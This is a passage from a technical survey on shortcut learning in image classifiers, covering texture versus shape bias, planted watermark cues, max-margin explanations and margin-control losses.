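Classifiers built on current encoders can learn such cues when someone plants them. *SwordBench* (2026) printed a different watermark on the training images of each of ten ImageNet classes, then trained classifiers on the outputs of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on captions. For some combinations of class and watermark, the wrong watermark significantly lowered accuracy. The outputs of all three encoders must therefore contain information about the lettering. Because the experiment made the watermarks predictive on purpose, it does not show how much these encoders would rely on watermarks after ordinary training.

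*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, which here apparently means how far apart an object and its setting are in meaning. Its control images show the object alone on black, on white and on random noise, which guards against oddities of any one artificial background. A steady decline would suggest that surroundings still affect recognition to varying degrees, and that a test with only "usual" and "unusual" backgrounds misses part of the effect.

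Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, try to fix the dataset without a list of cues. They search each training image for regions whose removal would push the network towards a competing class, such as from "goose" to "coot". They fill those regions with blurred or averaged colours and train the network on the altered image with its original label, so that it must use the remaining evidence. They report that this raised a CLIP network's accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. However, the search selects whatever the network depends on most, which may be the goose's head as easily as the lake. Hiding the head could teach the network to use the lake more, so higher accuracy alone does not show that it relies less on backgrounds.

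Developers who have a list of suspected cues increasingly use generative models to edit them, for example by replacing a background or removing a watermark. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. It also cites a proof that finding them all is impossible in general without outside information, because two causal explanations can fit the same training data and disagree about which feature is stable. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that standard tests, too, mainly check whether a network avoids shortcuts someone has already identified, so a network that has switched to an unknown one can still pass.

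## Texture against shape

A network can rely too heavily on an object's texture, as well as on features outside the object such as backgrounds, companion objects and watermarks. It might recognise elephants by their wrinkled grey skin and ignore their outline. Unlike the grass behind a cow, skin is part of the animal, and for labels like "zebra" or "stone wall", the pattern is much of what the label describes. Texture becomes a shortcut when the network's makers also want it to recognise line drawings and bronze statues of elephants.

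Work on texture and shape offers the most direct available comparison of remedies, because researchers have given the same test to networks with different training images, objectives and architectures. Later studies found serious faults in that test.

### Cats with elephant skin

According to the usual account, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture came from different kinds of object. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another but keeps the first picture's outlines, so that a cat, for example, can be given the skin of an elephant.

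They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or a mass of bottles, from 16 categories. Four standard networks had classified all of these correctly. For each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, they made five images, or 1,280 in total. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose two categories are the same. The score is

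shape bias = *n*<sub>shape</sub> / (*n*<sub>shape</sub> + *n*<sub>texture</sub>),

where *n*<sub>shape</sub> counts the answers that match the shape and *n*<sub>texture</sub> those that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks had a far lower shape bias, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A network trained on OpenImages instead of ImageNet had a similar texture bias. The bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, which suggests that part of the result depends on how the images are made.

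### Recognition from small patches

A network could prefer texture on ImageNet only if local detail predicts the labels well. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well by building networks that cannot see anything larger than a small patch. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which many of the 3 × 3 filters become 1 × 1 filters, so that each unit in the last layer receives input from a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The score for class *k* is

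ℓ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = (1/*P*) Σ<sub>p</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> · φ(*x*<sub>p</sub>),

where *x*<sub>p</sub> is one of the *P* overlapping patches of the image, φ turns a patch into 2,048 numbers and *w*<sub>k</sub> holds the weights for the class. Because the formula averages over patches and ignores their positions, a picture of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

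On images 224 pixels wide, a BagNet with 17-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. With 33-pixel patches, its accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The patches with the most evidence for "tench" showed the angler's fingers against a greenish background, and those for "flamingo" showed beaks.

BagNets therefore show that small fragments are statistically valid cues for most of ImageNet. The evidence that ordinary networks rely on them varies with the network. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of images correctly, and still classified 79.4% correctly after an algorithm scrambled their layout but kept their local patterns. When Brendel and Bethge masked several patches more than 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of masking each patch alone, much as it would be for a BagNet. Deeper networks departed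 further from this sum, so they combine more information from distant parts of the image.

A 33-pixel patch can also contain a whole beak or eye, so success with patches this size is evidence that networks can use local information, which includes small shapes as well as texture.

### Repainting ImageNet

To test whether the training data cause the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the label, but the outlines mostly remain. The table gives top-five accuracy.

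| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The collapse of the smallest BagNet confirms that repainting removes most of the fine local cues. A ResNet-50 can still learn the task, and training on the repainted images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change to its architecture. (The test images came from a different style-transfer algorithm, so the network had not simply learned to see through one kind of repainting.)

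Training on this dataset alone lowered top-one accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on it together with ImageNet brought accuracy back to 74.6%, and a final round on ImageNet alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original network's accuracy.

### Crops, colours and blur

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) compared the sources of the bias more systematically. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn. One of their tasks used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so shape and texture were both letters, at different sizes. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

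Hermann and colleagues then trained networks on ImageNet, changing one thing at a time. Data augmentation had the largest effect. Developers normally train on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of a dog contains fur but often no recognisable outline, so training on such crops rewards a network for using texture. When they used central crops instead, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

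Adding other changes to the images raised the shape bias further. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
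| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| All changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion and blur cost no ordinary accuracy. The later steps, which took the network past 50%, cost about five points in all.

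Changing the objective had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues trained networks without labels, then fitted a classifier to their outputs. A ResNet-50 that learned to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. Its shape bias was higher mainly because it named the texture much less often (29.8% of images, compared with 48.2%). It named the shape correctly only slightly more often (14.2%, compared with 13.5%). SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. Training on labels with SimCLR's augmentations produced a shape bias of 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain SimCLR's higher shape bias.

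Architecture mattered even less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention changed its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. In local attention, the network computes from the image how strongly each position should influence its neighbours. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%. However, among 16 accurate ImageNet networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

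The networks also contained more information about shape than their answers showed. A linear classifier using the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers could identify the shape in 77.9% of the conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. Accuracy for shape then declined through the final layers. A network's preference for texture is therefore weak evidence about whether it can extract shape.

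### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They argue that forcing a network to choose between two cues shows which one is more conspicuous in an artificial image, and that the network may depend on a different one in ordinary photographs. They also object that the repainting used to make the 1,280 images carries over colours and small shapes along with texture, and that it covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies more of the picture. They add that the icons participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape.

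They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and suppressed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of each photograph, again for a fifth of a second, and chose its category from an alphabetical list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

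| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, plain training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
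| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The last four networks are vision transformers, and the others are CNNs. The plainly trained ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. The same measurements for each ImageNet class support this conclusion. In 88% of the classes, a plainly trained ResNet50 lost more accuracy from disrupted local shape than from suppressed texture. The exceptions included "zebra", "guacamole" and "stone wall".

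The comparison between cues is less secure than it looks, because the alterations differ in strength. On the paper's own measures, almost the same bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. There is better evidence in the shuffled images themselves. Shuffling hardly alters the texture, and yet the plainly trained ResNet50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy, so texture alone cannot explain its success on ordinary photographs. Since it coped well with tiles about 75 pixels wide but badly with tiles of 37, it seems to need structures of intermediate size, perhaps a head or a wheel. (The artificial edges between tiles may also have confused it.)

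### A training recipe and its exceptions

The two ResNet50s share an architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. The modern recipe has stronger augmentation, more regularisation and a longer schedule, so it changes more than the data. Such recipes often involve blanking out part of an image or pasting in part of another, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may prepare a network for shuffled tiles in particular.

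The scoring rule also affects the size of the gap between networks and people. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When the researchers instead took the network's most probable category as its answer, accuracy on the 6 × 6 images rose to 36% for the plain ResNet50, 67% for the modern one and 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which came close to the human score. Part of the networks' apparent failure was therefore low confidence.

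EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvMixer remained strongly dependent on local shape, and EfficientNetV2 did slightly worse than ConvMixer, so modern training evidently does not guarantee an improvement. MobileNetV3 has only 5.4 million weights and may lack the capacity to use more cues, but EfficientNet has 30 million, more than the 25.6 million in the ResNet50s. These architectures may keep the networks tied to small structures, or their training recipes may have lacked whatever helped ResNet50. The second explanation remains possible because all the networks were pretrained, and no two designs are known to have shared a recipe. Burgert and colleagues say that the contributions of architecture and training still need a systematic evaluation.

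The results weaken the idea that transformers use shape because of their architecture. ViT kept 64% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, almost the same as the modern ResNet50. CLIP's network came closest to people on every alteration except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. But CLIP was also trained on different data and with a different objective.

The same architecture can depend on different cues when the task changes. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on medical images and on aerial photographs, with plain training throughout. Compared with networks in other fields, those trained on medical images generally lost the most performance when colour was removed, and those trained on aerial photographs generally lost the most when texture was suppressed. A wheat field seen from above has no distinctive outline, so texture is presumably the intended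 feature there.

### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, identify a flaw in the shape-bias ratio. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, although the second is ten times better at using either cue. The ratio can also rise mainly because a network gets worse at using texture, as it did for the network trained on rotations.

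People also have trouble identifying the cues in the old images. When 22 participants tried to name both shape and texture, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The 95.9% shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues found in people may therefore be due partly to textures that were hard to identify.

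CNNs also do poorly when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are allowed. Their top prediction matched the shape in an average of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual procedure counts only the categories in the test, which hides how often a network's top prediction is a class outside it.

The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue separately. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images of each. Shape images show white contours on black. Texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. For each cue, the network's score is

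sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/*r*<sub>i</sub>,

where *N* is the number of images and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the position of the right class in the network's full ranking for image *i*. A class ranked first adds 1 to the sum and a class ranked second adds ½. Agreement among 66 participants was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The table compares five versions of ResNet-50 on both tests.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Old shape bias |
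|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| The same, then ImageNet alone | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| A modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias on the old test, although it made the network less sensitive to both shape and texture. The modern training recipe made the network much more sensitive to both but barely changed its shape bias on the old test. Training on Stylized-ImageNet increased the use of shape, though by less than the modern recipe did. The version that surpassed standard accuracy after a final round of training on ImageNet kept most of this gain on the new test but almost none on the old one.

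Kim and colleagues chose distinctive classes for their test. When they used more ambiguous classes, most of the differences between training methods were no longer statistically significant. They also validated the test partly by checking that it ranked training methods as they expected. Because the shape and texture scores come from different classes, they are better suited to comparing networks than to telling whether a single network relies more on shape or texture.

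### What the new test says about architecture

Architecture clearly limits a network's use of shape when it prevents the network from detecting large structures. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a shape sensitivity of only 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the one with 33-pixel patches, while texture sensitivity was 0.72 and 0.80, respectively. Across CNNs, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a single unit in the last layer (rank correlation 0.94). Texture sensitivity tended to be higher in networks with smaller receptive fields. Kim and colleagues note that these correlations do not establish a cause. The BagNets probably account for part of the correlations because they have by far the smallest receptive fields.

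Among transformers, designs that build up from local detail to the whole image scored highest on shape. Two sizes of plain ViT scored 0.72 and 0.75, two of Swin 0.77 and 0.80, and two of CMT, which combines convolutions with attention, 0.83 and 0.89. CNNs with standard training scored at most 0.69. But the transformers were trained with augmentations that the CNNs lacked, so this gap doesn't show that attention favours shape. With modern training recipes, ResNet-50 scored from about 0.75 to 0.85, within the range of the transformers.

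The original claim is still right that people differ from networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way, since the networks depend far more on small structures being intact. But "texture" is a poor name for these structures, and convolution does not force networks to prefer them. Training greatly changes this preference even when the architecture stays the same. The choice of architecture matters most when it prevents the network from using large shapes.

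### Does using shape help on unfamiliar images?

Geirhos and colleagues thought that a stronger shape bias would make a network more robust, because noise and bad weather spoil texture more than outlines. Their results on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, support this only in part. On its standard error score, where lower is better, the original ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and one trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet scored 69.3. But the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3. It was 16 points less accurate than the original on clean photographs, so although corruption reduced its accuracy by less, it did no better than the original on corrupted ones. Burgert and colleagues also cite work suggesting that stylised images can make a network more robust whether or not its shape bias increases.

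Hermann and colleagues found a similar pattern with sketches, where accuracy did not rise in step with shape bias. Colour distortion alone provided 5.7 points of the gain on ImageNet-Sketch, while shape bias rose only from 19.5% to 25.8%. From the addition of noise onwards, shape bias rose from 36% to 62%, but accuracy on sketches stayed between 30% and 31%.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a relationship between shape bias and accuracy across differently trained networks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as shape bias rose, though they caution that this does not prove causation. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for networks, the best network had a shape bias of only 17%, but the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, did 10.4% worse. On several other tests, adversarially trained networks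 followed a different trend from the rest.

These findings show that the old ratio does not reliably predict o.o.d. accuracy. They are weaker evidence about shape itself, because adversarial training can raise the ratio while lowering sensitivity to shape. On the new test, the ResNet-50s that were more sensitive to either shape or texture were also more accurate on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues did not relate these scores to o.o.d. accuracy, so the benefit of relying more on shape is still best documented for sketches and stylised pictures, where texture is of little use for recognising objects.

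## Why training prefers a shortcut when a perfect feature is available

Networks can take shortcuts even when the intended feature fully determines the label, as in the earlier example of blond hair in portraits. Puli and colleagues explain that, among the rules that fit the data, standard training favours the one with the smallest weights, and a rule that uses a shortcut can need smaller weights than one that doesn't. Their proposed remedy changes only the loss function.

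### A task with a perfect input

They reproduced the problem in a task simple enough to analyse. Each example has a label *y*, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a list of *d* numbers,

*x* = (*Bz*, *y*, δ).

The first number is the shortcut. In the training data, *z* equals the label *y* for 90% of examples and −*y* for the rest. The second number is the label itself, so a rule that uses only this number is always right. Setting *B* = 10 makes the shortcut ten times as large as this perfect input. The remaining *d* − 2 numbers, δ, are random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

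Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, on 1,000 examples with *d* = 300. They reversed the shortcut in the test examples, so it matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier was right on every training example but on fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing. Its training loss had fallen to about a billionth, so training had not stalled before reaching a good fit.

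The classifier was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut matched the label, but on only about 30% of those where it did not. It had fitted the roughly 100 such exceptions in the training set by memorising their noise, which does not help with new examples. It had only 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, although researchers often attribute memorisation to having more weights than examples. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples failed in the same way.

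### Margins and small weights

For a classifier with weights *w*, the score is *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, and the margin on an example is *m* = *y* · *f*(*x*). The margin is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + *e*<sup>−m</sup>), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

Once every training example has a positive margin, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss again. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and only their proportions settle. These proportions depend mostly on the examples with the smallest margins. A margin of 5 costs 0.0067 and a margin of 10 only 0.000045, so examples with large margins contribute almost nothing to the loss. Training gradually turns the weights towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for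 weights of a given length. This max-margin solution has the same direction as the weights that solve

minimise ‖*w*‖² subject to *y*<sub>i</sub>(*w* · *x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent tends to this solution whenever a linear classifier can separate the two classes. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that gradient descent approaches it very slowly, at a rate of 1/log *t* after *t* steps, so the solution describes where training is heading more accurately than where it stops. *Position* (2026) recounts that Lyu and Li extended the result to a broad class of deep networks and found, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, that margins kept growing relative to the weights after the training error reached zero.

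### What each rule costs

Suppose there are 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs, and the shortcut is again ten times larger than the perfect input. A rule that uses only the perfect input needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its squared weight norm ‖*w*‖² is 1.

The alternative is to use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1 to every example that follows it and −1 to the 10 exceptions. The squared weight is 0.01.
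2. The exceptions need another 2 each. Multiply each exception's noise by its label, add up the ten results, and use 2/10,000 of the sum as the weights on the noise. Since 10,000 noise values have a total squared size of about 10,000, each exception gains about 2. Noise from different examples is nearly unrelated, so the other margins hardly change.
3. The squared norm of these noise weights is about 10 × 10,000 × (2/10,000)² = 0.004.

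The total is about 0.014, or 1/*B*² + 4*k*/*d* for *k* exceptions. Chance overlaps in the noise will leave some margins slightly below 1. With 1,000 training examples, enlarging all the weights by about a quarter would correct this and raise the total to about 0.02.

A rule could also combine the perfect input with memorised noise, and would then need less than 1. For 1,000 examples, a bound in Puli and colleagues' proof implies that any rule relying at least as much on the perfect input as on the shortcut needs at least about 0.07, which is still more than the shortcut needs.

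This accounting may also explain why penalising large weights, the usual remedy for memorisation, helped little. In a version of the experiment with 800 inputs, a very light penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and heavier ones made it worse. The penalty favours rules with small weights, and the shortcut needs less weight because it is larger.

The calculation does not fully explain the original experiment. With about 100 exceptions and 298 noise inputs, the same formula gives 1.35, which is more than the perfect input needs on its own. The trained classifier presumably combined all three kinds of input in proportions that this simple construction cannot predict.

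### Two theorems about margins

The first theorem gives conditions under which the shortcut is sure to dominate. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *k* the number of exceptions, and let *w*<sub>z</sub> and *w*<sub>y</sub> be the max-margin weights on the shortcut and the perfect input. There are constants *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and *N*<sub>0</sub> such that, if

*n* > *N*<sub>0</sub>, 0 < *k* < *n*/10, *d* ≥ *C*<sub>1</sub> *k* log(3*n*) and *B* > *C*<sub>2</sub>√(*d*/*k*),

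then *B* *w*<sub>z</sub> > *w*<sub>y</sub> with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*). In words, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the perfect input if exceptions are rare, there is enough noise to memorise them cheaply, and the shortcut is large enough. On a new exception, the two contributions add up to *w*<sub>y</sub> − *B* *w*<sub>z</sub>, which is negative, so the classifier is right at most half the time.

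These conditions are far more demanding than the experiment suggests. With the values in the proof, *C*<sub>1</sub> is more than 5 million, so 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples would require about 450 million noise inputs and a shortcut thousands of times larger than the perfect input. Puli and colleagues also show that the theorem can hold with fewer weights than examples, but with these constants, that requires more than 100 million examples. Neither their experiment nor the calculation above meets the conditions. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism exists, but the evidence that it operates at ordinary sizes comes from the experiments.

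The second theorem concerns rules that give every training example the same margin. If *d* < *n* and

*y*<sub>i</sub>(*w* · *x*<sub>i</sub>) = *b* for every *i*, with *b* > 0,

then with probability 1 *w* = (0, *b*, 0, …, 0), so the rule uses only the perfect input. Any weight on the shortcut would raise most margins and lower those of the exceptions, and there are too few noise weights to even them out exactly. The proof needs at least one exception in the training set, because a shortcut without exceptions would give equal margins too. It also needs more examples than weights. Large image networks usually have far more weights than examples, and many different rules can then produce equal margins.

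The margin argument also applies to dataset fixes. Giving exceptions more weight in the loss leaves the max-margin solution unchanged, because the solution depends on which examples are present, not on their weights. Discarding some ordinary examples can change the solution, but a smaller training set is easier to memorise.

### Losses that penalise large margins

Puli and colleagues propose an objective fix, margin control, which replaces cross-entropy with a loss that falls until the margin reaches a certain size and then rises. The simplest version adds a penalty on the squared score:

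loss = log(1 + *e*<sup>−m</sup>) + λ *f*(*x*)².

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises to about 10 at a margin of 10. A classifier that relies on the shortcut gives larger margins to ordinary examples than to exceptions. The loss favors more even margins, which the classifier can achieve by relying more on the perfect input.

Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this version in 2021, for a different reason, as spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues added three others. One uses a gentler penalty, λ log(1 + *f*(*x*)²). Another, σ-stitch, follows ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then reverses it, so that overshooting the margin is penalized as much as falling short. The last, σ-damp, multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. On the linear task, all four brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it.

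They then tested the losses on photographs by fine-tuning a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, where the background of water or land usually matches the bird. They compared the losses with two earlier methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Both methods train one network to predict which images break the correlation, then use its predictions to train another.

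The table gives worst-group accuracy. For the columns marked "groups known", Puli and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate using validation images labeled by both class and shortcut. For the other columns, they used only the class labels.

| Method | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
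| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% |

Every margin-control loss did better than standard training, and the advantage on CelebA was greatest when the groups were unknown. Margin control needs no shortcut labels for training and takes no longer than standard training, while the two-stage methods took four to nine times as long on these tasks. But group labels still help in choosing settings, since CelebA scores fell by 4 to 11 points without them. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two CelebA runs of standard training with known groups differed widely. The tables also leave out ordinary accuracy, so they do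 not show whether margin control lowers it.

Standard training can perform better than its reputation suggests if developers tune it carefully. Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. On CelebA, standard training's worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points and exceeded 60% with only two of the combinations. The researchers suggest that large values of both settings keep training too unstable for margins to grow, which has an effect similar to margin control. The margin-control losses exceeded 70% with all eight, although the researchers also tuned each loss's own settings for each combination.

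None of the methods comes close to 100% accuracy on CelebA, partly because some of its labels are wrong. When Puli and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of images from each group, it reached 89% on its worst group, and many of its "errors" were blond people whom the dataset labels as not blond.

### Simple features

In the linear task, the shortcut and the perfect input are equally simple but differ in size and reliability. Features in photographs also differ in complexity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, while two classes that alternate in five separate bands require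 four.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" (Shah et al., 2020) reports experiments on datasets with 50 features, each of which was enough to determine the label. One feature could separate the classes with a single cut, and the other 49 needed four. Shuffling a feature's values among the examples breaks its link with the label, so accuracy falls if a trained network relies on that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, but shuffling all the complex ones made almost no difference. The same happened with images that had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle below. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either part was enough to determine the label, but the networks used only the digit.

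The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In one dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy while the complex features allowed 100%, so this preference lowered i.i.d. accuracy as well. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training corrected the preference. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

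Shah and colleagues' finding seems at odds with the max-margin account. A boundary that used all the features would lie further from the examples, but their networks learned one that passed close to them. The results may be compatible, because the theory for deep networks defines margins relative to the size of the weights rather than as distances from the examples to the boundary. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity describes what a network learns early in training but does not explain why it fails to learn a more predictive feature later. Their linear task shows that training can favor a shortcut that is no simpler than the more predictive feature.

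### Availability, depth and nonlinearity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They made a feature more available by scaling up its values, or less available by passing it through layers of nonlinear transformations. To measure shortcut bias, they compared a network's reliance on the more available feature with that of the statistically best classifier, so that reliance justified by the data did not count as bias.

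Their networks often relied too much on the available feature, and sometimes preferred it to a more accurate one. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the intended feature 90%, but the shortcut's values were 64 times larger, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to create it.

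They supported this with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks. Each feature has a size *a* and a predictivity Φ(μ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. A network with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. It is therefore more sensitive to a feature that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the first is more than about 1.24 times as large. The theorem predicts the direction of the bias better than its strength. It rests on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity.

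Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks are nearly unbiased, whereas Puli and colleagues' linear classifier failed badly. The results probably differ because neither of Hermann and colleagues' features was perfect. When no rule separates the classes, cross-entropy reaches its minimum at finite weights, and a linear classifier can offset a feature's larger size with a smaller weight. When a perfect feature lets many rules fit the training data, training favors rules with smaller weights, which gives a large shortcut the advantage.

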